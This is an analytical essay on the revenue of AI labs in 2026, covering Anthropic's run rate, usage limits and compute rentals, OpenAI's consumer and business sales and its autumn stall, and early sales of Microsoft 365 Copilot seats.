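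Annualizing growth in this way exaggerates small differences. If the run rate had grown 2.5 times in the quarter, the annualized figure would have been 39-fold, and if it had grown 3.5 times, 150-fold. Booked revenue is a steadier guide. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times the $1.16 billion of a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*. (The Next Web has a different "80-fold", the rise in the run rate over the two years to July 2026. That is about ninefold a year.)

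### Usage limits and the Memphis data center

Subscribers felt the shortage as tighter usage limits. A Claude subscription comes with one allowance that renews every five hours and another that renews every week. In late March 2026, Anthropic made the five-hour allowance run out faster during US weekday mornings but did not change the weekly one. Subscribers who moved heavy jobs to the evening could do as much as before, so Anthropic was probably short of chips only at the busiest hours.

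The timing of Anthropic's usage limits suggests that it was short of chips. Limits on a fixed-price plan can also result from bad pricing, as at GitHub, but bad pricing alone gives no reason to vary the limits by time of day, because a subscriber who costs more than they pay does so at any hour. Anthropic also loosened its limits when it announced a large rental of chips in May, doubling the five-hour allowance for paid users of Claude Code, its coding agent, and dropping the peak-hour reduction for individual subscribers.

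The company used prices as well as limits. It announced that from June 15 subscriptions would still cover chat and coding sessions run by a person, but automated programs would draw on a separate monthly credit at the rates developers pay. The change targeted the customers who cost the most to serve, since a program can run all night unattended. Anthropic's October prospectus still listed changing usage limits among its risks (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*).

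The chips that Anthropic rented in May are in Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis. The AI lab xAI built it, and SpaceX took it over when the two companies merged. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for exclusive use of the site, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and 300 megawatts of power. If each chip is at least as powerful as an H100, the deal added about a fifth to the computing power that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

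Spread over 220,000 chips, the payment comes to about $7.80 per chip per hour, nearly twice the market rent for a Blackwell in April. The rate may be lower, because the site has more than 220,000 chips and the payment could cover other capacity too. Anthropic presumably paid some of the premium to get a very large, working cluster at once, and some for flexibility, since InterCapital reports that the contract has a 90-day exit. Anthropic agreed to pay $15 billion a year, nearly a third of its $47 billion run rate at the time, for roughly a fifth more computing power, which it wouldn't have done if it had idle chips.

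Anthropic made larger deals the same spring, including agreements with Amazon for up to five gigawatts and with Google and the chip designer Broadcom for another five. Most of that capacity was for later years, though Anthropic expected nearly one gigawatt from Amazon by the end of 2026. The Memphis site was already running, so Anthropic could use it immediately.

### Research competes with customers for chips

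Anthropic's shortage in the spring was partly a choice, because it could have served more customers without renting more compute by taking chips away from research and training. It kept training because its sales depend on new models. More than 80% of its revenue comes from models six months old or less, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026), so a lab that stopped training to serve current customers would have little to sell them a year later.

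As a rough calculation, suppose that moving a tenth of the research and training budget to inference would have added about 15% to serving capacity in the third quarter of 2026, as it would have on the 2025 figures. If Anthropic had sold all of that extra capacity at its usual prices, it would have taken in about $2.5 billion more. But roughly $14 billion of that quarter's revenue depended on recent models. If the next model had come late or turned out worse, and Anthropic had lost a fifth of that revenue as a result, a single quarter's loss would have cancelled the gain.

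Ideally, a lab would divide its chips between research and serving customers so that an extra chip is worth the same in either use. But it can't measure the value of research nearly as well as it can measure sales, so its leaders have to guess. Anthropic's leaders evidently think research is worth a lot. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's core plan as using AI to speed up the development of better AI, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. On that view, using research chips to serve this quarter's customers would raise revenue now but lose the company more later.

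A lab can partly ease the trade-off between training models and serving customers. It can train on some of the chips that customers leave idle at night, although large training runs need many chips working together without interruption. It can also choose which customers to serve first. Limiting subscribers' usage at busy hours doesn't directly reduce its revenue, and it frees chips for developers who pay for every token.

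That helps explain how Anthropic's revenue could rise by 144% in the second quarter despite the shortage. Its capacity almost certainly grew far more slowly, so it must have earned more from each chip. It could have done so by keeping chips busier, running its models more efficiently, moving chips from research to serving customers, or favoring customers who paid by usage. A shortage of compute can reduce revenue without preventing very fast growth.

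### Who buys Claude

In October 2026, Anthropic revealed who these customers were in its prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports that about 80% of revenue in the first half of the year was usage-based. Most of Anthropic's revenue therefore rises and falls with customers' usage. Morningstar's analyst called such revenue repeatable but not necessarily contractual.

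This figure measures usage-based revenue, and it matches only by coincidence the estimate, common before the filing, that businesses brought in about 80% of revenue. A company that buys fixed-price seats for its staff adds to business revenue but not to usage-based revenue, while a freelance programmer who pays by the token does the reverse. The usage-based share therefore can't establish how much revenue comes from businesses. That share could be more than 80% if company subscriptions are large, and InterCapital puts it at about 85%.

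Large customers bring in most of the revenue. More than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each in the twelve months to September 30, 2026, compared with about 950 a year earlier. Sacra reports that they contributed $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue, and that about 40 million smaller customers contributed the rest. On average, a large customer paid about $2.2 million over the year and a small one about $230. The large customers include some "prosumers", individuals who buy AI for professional work, as well as companies.

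Spending is concentrated even among the large customers. Rijo reports that more than 1,900 of them spent over $1 million and about 250 spent over $10 million. The five largest provided $8.3 billion, or about 25% of Anthropic's revenue, in the first nine months of 2026, though none provided more than 10%.

Most of the heavy use comes from programming. People on Claude Enterprise, the plan for large organizations, who didn't use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average. The top 5% of Claude Code users on the plan spent about 20 times as much, or up to about $1,500 a month, according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026). Anthropic's revenue depends heavily on how many people give Claude long technical jobs, and much less on how many have an account. Revenue could grow a great deal if office work used as many tokens as programming does, but that hadn't happened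 in 2026.

About 48% of revenue came from sales through cloud companies. Gross reporting counts the part of each sale that these companies keep as Anthropic's revenue, so it raises the total more when more sales go through them. If they keep 20% of each sale, the low end of Epoch AI's range, net reporting would reduce Anthropic's revenue by almost 10%. If they keep 30%, the reduction would be 14%. In the spring, a person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that the reduction would be 6% to 10%. That estimate looks low for later in the year, unless the cloud companies keep less than Epoch AI infers.

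### What a retention rate of 900% means

Net revenue retention is what a group of customers spends now as a percentage of what the same group, including customers who have since left, spent a year earlier. Anthropic's was about 900% on September 30, 2026, so the group was spending about $900 for every $100 it had spent a year earlier. In June, before the filing, PitchBook (2026) had estimated 140%, with an upper bound of 170%.

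The figure leaves out Pro and Max, Anthropic's subscriptions for individuals. Those customers pay a fixed price, so they can't increase their spending ninefold without changing plans, and many presumably cancel after a few months. Including them would lower the figure, perhaps by a lot.

Much of Anthropic's growth still came from existing customers. Its quarterly revenue was about twelve times that of a year earlier. If retention had been 900% across the whole business, existing customers would have supplied about three-quarters of that revenue. The real share is probably somewhat smaller because of the subscriptions missing from the retention figure. Companies rarely spend nine times as much on a product that has disappointed them, so this is good evidence that demand in the preceding year was real.

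However, the retention figure is poor evidence about demand in the autumn. A customer that spent $10,000 in September 2025 and $90,000 in both July and September 2026 would have a retention of 900%, even though its spending hadn't grown for two months. Something similar seems to have happened with Anthropic's largest accounts.

### From July to September

Anthropic's booked revenue grew quickly in the third quarter, but less than before in both dollars and percentage terms.

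| Quarter of 2026 | Booked revenue | Added since previous quarter | Growth over previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $4.7 billion | – | – |
| April–June | $11.6 billion | $6.8 billion | 144% |
| July–September | $17.0 billion | $5.4 billion | 47% |

Annualized the same way as the 80-fold figure, growth fell from about 36-fold in the second quarter to less than fivefold in the third, which would still be fast for almost any other company.

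The monthly figures show a sharper slowdown. If sales had matched July's $65 billion run rate for the whole quarter, revenue would have been $16.3 billion, or 41% more than in the second quarter, so most of the 47% growth had already happened by the end of July. In October, Blodget (2026) concluded in *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)* that the company had barely grown from July to September. SaaStr puts growth in August and September at about 3% to 4% a month. The run rate had risen by an average of about 33% a month from January to July.

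Sacra's figures suggest that growth nearly stopped among Anthropic's five largest customers. They provided about 25% of revenue over the first nine months of the year but only 21% in the third quarter, so their share in the first half was about 29%. If it was also 29% in the second quarter, their spending rose only from about $3.4 billion in that quarter to $3.6 billion in the third, while other customers' spending rose by more than 60%. Rounding in the figures could put the top five's growth anywhere from roughly zero to 15%, but it can't explain the whole gap. The five may also not be the same companies in each period.

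Payment data from Ramp, a corporate card provider, fits this pattern. SaaStr reports that the 1% of Ramp customers that spend the most on AI per employee spent less in September than in July, while the typical customer's small bill kept rising.

### Price cuts, rivals, summer and scarce chips

**Price cuts** are the easiest explanation to check because they have a dollar figure. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors that cheaper new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Third-quarter revenue would have had to be about $1.4 billion higher to match the second quarter's dollar increase, so price cuts account for roughly two-fifths of that gap. They explain hardly any of the fall in the growth rate, which would have been about 52% without them, still far below the second quarter's 144%. Even these estimates assume that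 customers would have bought just as much at the old prices.

Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, thinks falling prices for the leading models were the main cause of the slowdown, and SaaStr agrees. SaaStr also cites Anthropic's statement that a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. The $600 million might not include all of that saving, because a model that uses fewer tokens for a task lowers the bill even if the price per token stays the same. But October was a very good month for sales, and Opus 5.5 was still the newest model late that month. If cheaper tasks had been the main cause of the slowdown, October should have been a bad month too.

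Mowshowitz mainly attributes the slower quarter to competition from rivals' models. He writes that people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, that OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and that Fable, another Anthropic model, had problems over data retention. Anthropic is unusually exposed to this competition because most of its revenue comes from recent models and is billed by usage, so customers can switch to another lab without canceling anything.

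Ramp's data partly supports this. In September, the share of its customers paying OpenAI rose by 1.1 percentage points to 40.6%, while the share paying Anthropic rose by only a quarter of a point to 43.8%. Spending shifted less than customer counts, and Anthropic still had 60.5% of the token spending on Ramp in the week ending October 23. OpenAI also fell short of investors' hopes. *Anthropic营收增速下滑，AI股遭抛售* (吕, 2026), a report in the Chinese business press, put OpenAI's run rate at about $50 billion at the end of September, when the market had expected nearly $70 billion. So Anthropic probably lost some work to OpenAI, but much of the growth that investors expected didn't go to either company.

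A summer lull explains less of the $1.4 billion shortfall, which is about 8% of third-quarter revenue, though SaaStr may dismiss it too quickly. SaaStr argues that the December holidays reduced use by about 20% for two weeks, or 3% of a quarter's use, so a summer lull would have to be two and a half times as large to account for the shortfall. But summer holidays last longer. Spending by Ramp's heaviest users fell 13% in August and then recovered most of the loss. If all of Anthropic's customers had cut spending by 13% for one month, quarterly revenue would have fallen about 4% short, which is half the gap. However, the heaviest users still spent less in September, when people were back at work, than in July, which weakens the seasonal explanation.

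Compute was certainly scarce in the third quarter, when Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term capacity. It is less clear that the shortage held back sales, because Anthropic had more chips than in the spring, with the Memphis site running, yet grew much more slowly. If compute had been the only limit, new capacity should have brought in new revenue almost in proportion, unless nearly all of that capacity went to training. Outsiders can't rule that out without knowing how Anthropic divided its chips.

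The price cuts are also evidence against compute as the main limit. A lab that is turning buyers away has little reason to offer discounts. It might still lower the price of a new model that uses less computing capacity per task. But sellers offer contractual discounts to win or keep customers, so these discounts suggest that Anthropic had to compete for large accounts.

Competition from rivals and Anthropic's prices seem to explain the stall among the biggest spenders best, because these companies have the most to gain from negotiating a discount or moving some of their work elsewhere. A summer lull should have shown up among smaller customers as well. Anthropic's sales in August and September were therefore probably limited mainly by demand for its own models at the prices it charged. Compute remained scarce across the market, as the doubling of Google Cloud's revenue in the same quarter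 suggests, but the scarcity seems to have raised Anthropic's costs more than it reduced its sales.

### October's rebound

The only figure for the fourth quarter suggests a recovery. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*, reports that Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion on October 31, 2026, and calculates that it was about $71 billion a month earlier. It rose 14% in October, compared with about 4% or 5% a month in August and September.

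A better model, the end of summer and extra capacity could each have contributed. Labor Day probably contributed a little too, because businesses use less AI on that US public holiday and it fell within the 28 days used to calculate the September run rate.

Investors had hoped Anthropic's run rate would exceed $100 billion by the end of the year, according to 赵's article *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好”* on a Chinese financial news site. At the late-summer pace of growth, the run rate would have reached about $89 billion. To reach the target from $81 billion, Anthropic needed to grow about 11% a month in November and December, which was slower than its growth in October.

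A recovery will take longer to appear in booked revenue. If the run rate stayed at $81 billion, the fourth quarter would bring in about $20 billion, or 19% more than the third. To match the third quarter's increase of $5.4 billion, Anthropic would have to book $22.4 billion. The company warned in its filing that growth in the run rate would slow, possibly sharply. The year-end run rate may also understate the strength of the business. If customers again use 20% less over the holidays, in the last two weeks of December, the drop will affect half of the 28-day window and make the usage part of the run rate about 10% too low.

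## OpenAI's consumer and business revenue, and its flat autumn of 2026

OpenAI's sales stopped growing in October 2026, just as Anthropic's recovered. OpenAI earns about as much from consumers as from businesses, and serves both with the same models and pool of compute. Comparing the two groups within one company avoids the accounting differences that make OpenAI hard to compare with Anthropic.

### From mostly consumers to half and half

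In October 2024, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told Bloomberg that consumers brought in about 75% of revenue. On November 10, 2026, she said consumers and businesses now each contributed half. Business sales had doubled from the second quarter to the third, while consumer sales had grown 20%, according to *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026).

Those growth rates agree with the company's totals. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports revenue of $6.7 billion in the second quarter and $10 billion in the third. If businesses and consumers each paid $5 billion in the third quarter, the growth rates imply that businesses paid about $2.5 billion in the second and consumers about $4.2 billion, for a total of $6.7 billion.

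| Period | Revenue per quarter | From consumers | From businesses | Business share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $1.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $0.4 billion | 25% |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | $6.7 billion | $4.2 billion | $2.5 billion | 37% |
| Jul–Sep 2026 | $10.0 billion | $5.0 billion | $5.0 billion | 50% |

The 2024 row is a quarter of OpenAI's $6 billion annualized revenue for that year, divided according to Friar's October split. The other two rows show booked revenue. On these rough figures, consumer revenue grew more than fourfold in under two years, and business revenue grew about thirteenfold.

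Friar's growth rates don't fit a remark she made in an interview in mid-2026, when she already called revenue "about 50-50", according to The AI Corner's *OpenAI's $122B masterclass*. If the split had been even in the second quarter, those rates would have raised total revenue by 60% in the third, and business customers would have accounted for well over half of it. She may have been speaking loosely, or describing the latest weeks and not the whole quarter. OpenAI's statement to Fortune also differed slightly from Friar's. It said that the business *run rate* had doubled in the third quarter, as Forlini reports, which compares the end of the quarter with its start.

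Friar credited the business growth to coding and cybersecurity products and to Dots, a platform for AI agents that companies can use. Sales to small and medium-sized businesses grew more in the third quarter than in the previous six quarters combined. OpenAI had moved resources into Codex, its coding agent, and dropped some other projects, including a video app, according to *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026). Codex had almost no users in January 2026 and about 5 million by June.

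Businesses still spent far less with OpenAI than with Anthropic. If they make up about 85% of Anthropic's revenue, the figure in one estimate, they paid Anthropic about $14 billion in the third quarter, nearly three times what they paid OpenAI. Gross reporting of revenue enlarges Anthropic's lead but can't account for most of it.

Friar said one reason for the gap was that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had restricted its sales through other cloud companies. She said she had learned from Anthropic's success how valuable those sales could be. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud companies. OpenAI began offering ChatGPT Enterprise in Amazon's cloud store on November 9, and Friar expects such sales to help a great deal in 2027. The simple model of demand and capacity leaves out this kind of restriction, which can lose a lab sales even when it has willing buyers and spare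 chips.

The Microsoft contract may also have made OpenAI's second quarter look worse than it was. Revenue grew only 18% that quarter, when OpenAI gave up its share of what Microsoft earns from hosting OpenAI's models. On Semafor's figures, that share was worth up to $2 billion a year, or $500 million a quarter. With it, revenue could have grown by as much as 27%.

### A hundred million subscribers

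OpenAI had nearly 100 million paying users at the end of the third quarter of 2026, after adding about 22 million in three months. It also added 200 million free users. 孙 puts the paying share at about 8.5% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, up slightly from the previous quarter.

The average subscriber paid OpenAI roughly $18 a month, or $215 a year, close to the $20 monthly price of ChatGPT Plus. This estimate takes consumer revenue of about $5 billion for the quarter, subtracts perhaps $250 million of advertising, and divides the rest by an average of about 89 million paying subscribers. The true figure is higher if the 100 million include employees whose companies pay for them. Anthropic's 40 million smaller customers paid almost the same, about $230 each over the year to September, so the difference between the two companies is in Anthropic's large accounts.

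Consumer revenue grew because more people subscribed. The number of subscribers rose by about 28% during the quarter, and consumer revenue rose by 20%. Revenue lags behind subscriber growth because someone who joined in September paid for only one month of the quarter, but nothing in these figures suggests that the average subscriber paid more.

Subscriber growth slows once the people most willing to pay have signed up, and OpenAI's may have slowed in the autumn. If it had kept adding 22 million subscribers a quarter, it would have had about 115 million by early December. On December 2 it announced that it had passed 100 million, a milestone Friar had mentioned three weeks earlier. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because companies like to announce round numbers and the actual total may have been higher.

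### Advertising to everyone else

More than a billion people use ChatGPT without paying, and each of their questions uses compute. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would show them advertisements (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By the end of August, less than 200 days after the ads first appeared, tens of thousands of advertisers were paying OpenAI at a rate of $1 billion a year.

On December 3, Friar said that OpenAI's annualized ad revenue had risen from $2 billion to $3 billion in less than a month. However, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), OpenAI calculated the $3 billion from a single day's sales on Cyber Monday, one of the biggest online shopping days of the year in the United States. OpenAI took in about $8 million from ads that day, and an ordinary day in January will probably bring in less.

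Even at the Cyber Monday pace, advertising would provide only about 6% of OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI would earn about $2.70 a year in advertising from each free user, so it would take about 80 of them to match the revenue from one subscriber. If one more user in a hundred subscribed, OpenAI would earn another $2.6 billion or so a year, almost as much as from all its advertising.

Advertising is unusually useful to a lab that is short of chips because it can bring in more revenue without new computing capacity. OpenAI already uses compute to answer free users, and showing an ad beside the answer takes little more. Ad revenue can also grow without anyone becoming more willing to pay for AI.

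OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, seems to have drawn a similar conclusion about free users. In a memo to employees, reported on December 4, he wrote that "time-discounted revenue" would replace the number of users as the company's most important measure before it goes public. Projects that bring in money soon will therefore take priority.

### Friar's case that revenue follows compute

Friar made the best-known argument that compute limits OpenAI's sales. In January 2026 she wrote that the company's ability to serve customers, as measured by revenue, "directly tracks available compute". Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, gave three years of figures:

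| Year | Compute | Annualized revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 gigawatts | over $20 billion | about $10.5 billion |

She added that OpenAI firmly believed more compute in those years would have brought in customers and revenue faster. Podcast Digest's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar* reports that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya used the same rule of thumb, $10 billion a year per gigawatt, when he and his co-hosts interviewed her around June.

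A great deal of money depends on whether this ratio reflects cause and effect. Fortune (2025) reported that by November 2025 OpenAI had committed about $1.4 trillion to roughly 30 gigawatts of capacity, while its revenue was about $13 billion a year. At $10 billion per gigawatt, 30 gigawatts would bring in $300 billion a year. But if compute and revenue rose together for some other reason, the past ratio is little help in predicting what new data centers will earn.

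Compute and revenue can also rise together because companies order compute to match the sales they expect. A company that expects its sales to triple will order three times as much compute, and if its forecast is good, both will triple even if it never turns a customer away. Adding still more compute would not raise that company's sales. Friar's post describes OpenAI as buying this way, committing money in stages "against real demand signals". She also wrote that revenue pays for the next round of compute, so growth in sales is partly a cause of growth in compute, and she acknowledged that capacity sometimes exceeds use.

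Three years of data can't separate these explanations. Two quantities that both triple every year keep a constant ratio, whether or not they are related. Three annual figures also give only two growth rates for each series, and a straight line fits any two points.

Gigawatts are also a poor measure of the capacity to serve customers, because some of that power goes to training. *Building AI for the Long Term*, dig.watch's summary of a panel with Friar, reports that the cost of using ChatGPT's models fell from $33 to $0.09 per million tokens. A gigawatt in 2025 could presumably produce far more tokens than a gigawatt in 2023, yet it brought in about the same revenue. Competition could explain that, since it pushes the price of a token down as the cost of producing it falls. In that case, revenue per gigawatt could stay steady whether or not OpenAI had customers waiting.

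OpenAI's results for 2026 provide a harder test, because its growth changed abruptly. If its compute had kept tripling each year at a steady pace, it would have grown by about 32% a quarter. Revenue grew by 18% in the second quarter and by almost 50% in the third. Over the two quarters together it rose by about 76%, very close to the 73% that Friar's rule would predict. So the rule did fairly well over half a year, but it gave no warning of when the growth would come. (New data centers open at irregular intervals, so OpenAI's actual compute may not have grown steadily either.)

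New products explain the timing better. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in The Straits Times, credited competitive new models, "aggressive price cuts" and a greater focus on agents. Like Anthropic's discounts, the price cuts suggest that OpenAI was competing for buyers, unless its costs had also fallen. Revenue rose by nearly half while prices fell, so use must have risen even more, and OpenAI evidently had the capacity to serve it.

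Friar still described compute as scarce, saying around June that there were "just not enough tokens available" and that OpenAI wouldn't have enough compute in 2026. But in January, days after her post on compute, she described a "mismatch" between what AI can do and the value companies get from it, according to Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar*. Such a mismatch limits demand, and her post named practical adoption as the company's focus for 2026. The two views are compatible, since more compute could give OpenAI better models to sell in a year while many companies are still learning to use the ones they have.

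Friar's figures cover sales that OpenAI made, so they don't establish that it could have sold more with more compute between 2023 and 2025, though she may be right that it could have. Google's statement that it had orders it couldn't fill is better evidence of a shortage, because it concerns sales that a lack of compute prevented.

### Two months at $50 billion

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of both September and November 2026. The November figure was almost 20% below what the company had expected internally. Neither consumers nor businesses had increased their spending as much as OpenAI had planned, according to 东方财富网's *营收增长失速！OpenAI 11月年化收入500亿美元 比预期少20%* (2026), which summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* report of December 3.

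OpenAI is private and publishes no full accounts, so the public knows its revenue from executives' remarks and leaks. All the evidence for the stall comes from leaks.

| Figure | Who gave it |
|---|---|
| Third-quarter revenue of $10 billion | Anonymous sources, then Friar on November 10 |
| Business sales doubled; consumer sales up 20% | Friar on November 10 |
| About $50 billion annualized at the end of September | An anonymous source in October, then Friar in November |
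| About $50 billion annualized at the end of November | Anonymous sources only |
| Almost 20% below internal expectations | Anonymous sources only |
| Consumer and business spending both below plan | Anonymous sources only |

Leaked figures for OpenAI's revenue have been badly wrong before. On September 29, sources familiar with the company's finances told Axios that its annualized revenue was nearing $70 billion (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). Within two weeks, a source told Reuters that OpenAI had given investors a September figure of almost $50 billion, less than it had signaled earlier (KSL, *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*). Bloomberg then reported that OpenAI expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*). The figure Axios reported may have been this forecast,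 passed on as current revenue.

The November figures look more reliable because they agree with that forecast. OpenAI had to grow by about 12% a month to go from $50 billion at the end of September to $70 billion at the end of December. At that pace it would have reached $62.6 billion by the end of November, and $50 billion is 20% less than that. Two separate leaks therefore point to the same internal plan.

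Thanksgiving explains less than a quarter of the shortfall measured at the end of November. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI projects usage from recent data, so a holiday can lower its estimates. Thanksgiving fell on November 26, and many American offices also close the following day. If business revenue had fallen to zero on two of the 20 working days in the four-week window, the window's total would have been 5% too low. The real effect must have been smaller, because subscriptions don't stop for holidays and many customers are abroad.

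OpenAI's booked revenue, like Anthropic's, lags behind its run rate. Even if OpenAI's sales didn't grow between September and December, it would book about $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter and could truthfully announce growth of 25%.

### Weak demand for AI, or for OpenAI's models

The *Wall Street Journal*'s sources mainly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, the model family OpenAI released on November 17. Some early testers disliked it intensely. One well-known developer published a long letter titled "Why I hate GPT-6.2 Astra", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted on the day of release that the company had much to do to make its models easier to work with.

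But this came too late to be the main cause. By November 17, OpenAI had already gone almost seven weeks without the growth it had planned. A disappointing model could have prevented a recovery in the last two weeks of November, but growth was already slow in October.

Rivals' releases fit the timing better. When GPT-6 Astra came out on September 4, it matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in a general test of ability at 40% of the cost per task, according to 虎嗅网. Anthropic ended that cost advantage 19 days later with Claude Opus 5.5, which did most tasks about as well as Fable 5.1 for 40% of its price. On October 13 Google released Gemini 4 Argon at a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's price per token.

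Spending on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can buy many labs' models, moved in the same direction. Opus 5.5 took 33.4% of estimated spending there in its fourth week. GPT-6.2 Astra had 5.9% in the week to December 3, while GPT-6 Astra had 23.9% at the same point after its release. These shares overstate how easily OpenAI's customers leave, because OpenRouter attracts developers who like to switch. Each share also covers only one model, so a developer who stayed with GPT-6 Astra because GPT-6.2 was no better would lower the new model's share without reducing OpenAI's revenue.

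OpenAI's own price cuts may have mattered as much as its rivals. On September 30, the day before the flat period began, it released GPT-6.1 Sol. The company reported that Sol did as well as GPT-6 Astra on a test of difficult software engineering, for about a fifth of the cost per task. A customer who moved its coding from Astra to Sol would have to give OpenAI five times as much work to keep its bill the same, so use could have risen a lot while revenue stayed flat. If customers moved a fifth of OpenAI's $25 billion of annualized business revenue to Sol without doing more work, OpenAI would lose $4 billion a year, about a third of the gap between its actual and expected revenue.

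Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $71 billion to $81 billion in October, which suggests that businesses in general had not lost interest in AI. If OpenAI's stayed at $50 billion that month, the two companies' total rose 8%, from $121 billion to $131 billion. At that pace, it would grow to about two and a half times its size in a year. OpenAI had planned to add about $6 billion in October. Some of Anthropic's $10 billion increase was probably business that OpenAI had expected to win, although nobody has published figures that follow individual customers from one lab to the other.

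The two labs also stalled at different times. Anthropic barely grew in August and September, while OpenAI was growing fast, and OpenAI stopped growing when Anthropic recovered. This would happen if large buyers sent their work to whichever lab had the best recent model for the price.

Switching between labs explains less of the shortfall among consumers. ChatGPT subscribers don't choose a model for each task as developers do, and OpenAI's shortfall may come from people who never subscribed rather than from subscribers who left. More than nine in ten weekly users are still on the free version, so reluctance to pay is a more plausible explanation. Weak demand, at least for AI at about $18 a month, probably limited consumer revenue.

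Judging by OpenAI's behavior, a lack of compute is the least likely cause of the stall. In early December it expanded its partnerships with Amazon and Salesforce to reach more businesses. It also reversed a decision to stop supplying models to the coding tool Cursor, which now belongs to Elon Musk, one of its fiercest opponents. These moves suggest that OpenAI was looking for customers, although some of the agreements must have been in preparation for months. OpenAI was also using more of its own compute. In October its median researcher used AI agents worth $2,400 a day at public prices, 62% more than in September. OpenAI would have had less reason to allow this if paying customers had been waiting for the same chips, unless it valued the research more.

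Safety concerns may also have contributed to the stall. On November 30, OpenAI wrote that it had paused training and evaluation of its most powerful models in September to do safety research, and that it had lost ground to competitors as a result. A lab that delays its best model has less to sell, even if it has enough chips and its customers have money to spend.

OpenAI replied publicly that it is "still in the very early stages of realizing the economic potential of this technology". A spokesman pointed to its fast-growing advertising business and new opportunities in cybersecurity, and the company told Fortune that it was becoming more diversified. None of this contradicts the leaked figures. OpenAI also mentioned that its business run rate had doubled, but that happened before the stall began. The company didn't say that a shortage of compute had held back its sales, though that would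 have been an easy and flattering explanation if it were true.

OpenAI's forecasts seem consistent with flat sales at the end of 2026. Its latest projection is $105 billion of revenue in 2027, which 虎嗅网 describes as three times the 2026 total. That implies about $35 billion for 2026. OpenAI had booked about $22.4 billion by the end of September, so it would need $12.6 billion in the fourth quarter, almost exactly what a run rate of $50 billion would bring in. To reach $105 billion in 2027, its sales would have to average more than twice their November level.

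## Microsoft 365 Copilot and AI sold by the seat

OpenAI has to win businesses over before it can sell them anything. Microsoft already had the customers, since employers pay for more than 450 million seats of Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams. Its AI assistant for those programs, Microsoft 365 Copilot, doesn't require a new supplier, so its sales are a fairly direct test of how many employers think AI is worth paying for. (GitHub Copilot, for programmers, is a separate product.)

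### What a seat includes

Copilot drafts and summarizes documents and emails, builds slides and spreadsheets, and writes up meetings. It can draw on a company's emails, files and chats, which a general chatbot can't reach without extra setup. An employer buys a seat for each employee, either on top of the office subscription or in a bundle. The newest bundle, E7, combines Copilot with Microsoft's E5 office plan and tools for managing AI agents.

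Microsoft 365 Copilot's list price is $30 per employee per month, but in April 2026, Directions on Microsoft (2026) reported that many customers were paying 20% to 40% less, or $18 to $24.

Employees without a paid seat can use Copilot Chat, a more limited version, at no extra charge. Microsoft leaves these users out of its seat count (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats*). According to Microsoft, they outnumbered paid seats several times over in January 2026, which means the number of employees using workplace AI far exceeded the number whose employers were willing to pay extra for it.

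### From 15 million seats to over 30 million

Microsoft began selling Copilot to large companies in November 2023, but it didn't reveal the number of seats until January 2026.

| End of quarter | Paid Copilot seats | Paid Microsoft 365 business seats | Share with Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 15 million | over 450 million | 3.3% |
| March 2026 | over 20 million | about 457 million | 4.4% |
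| June 2026 | over 30 million | about 463 million | 6.5% |
| September 2026 | not disclosed | about 470 million | – |

The Copilot figures come from Microsoft's earnings calls. The office totals for March and June are estimates, interpolated linearly between the December figure and the 470 million that Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results*, gives for September. *Microsoft 365 Exceeds 450 Million Commercial Paid Seats* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2026) puts the total a year earlier at 446 million. The 5% growth Microsoft reported would bring that to 468 million, close to Redmond's figure.

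After more than two years on sale, Copilot had reached one office seat in thirty. This figure understates adoption among the employees most likely to need it, because Microsoft's office seats include many frontline workers, such as shop staff, who write few documents. If half of all office seats belonged to people who work mainly with documents, the June share among them would be about 13%.

Sales then sped up. Microsoft added about 5 million Copilot seats from January to March 2026 and about 10 million from April to June, so it sold as many in six months as in the previous 26.

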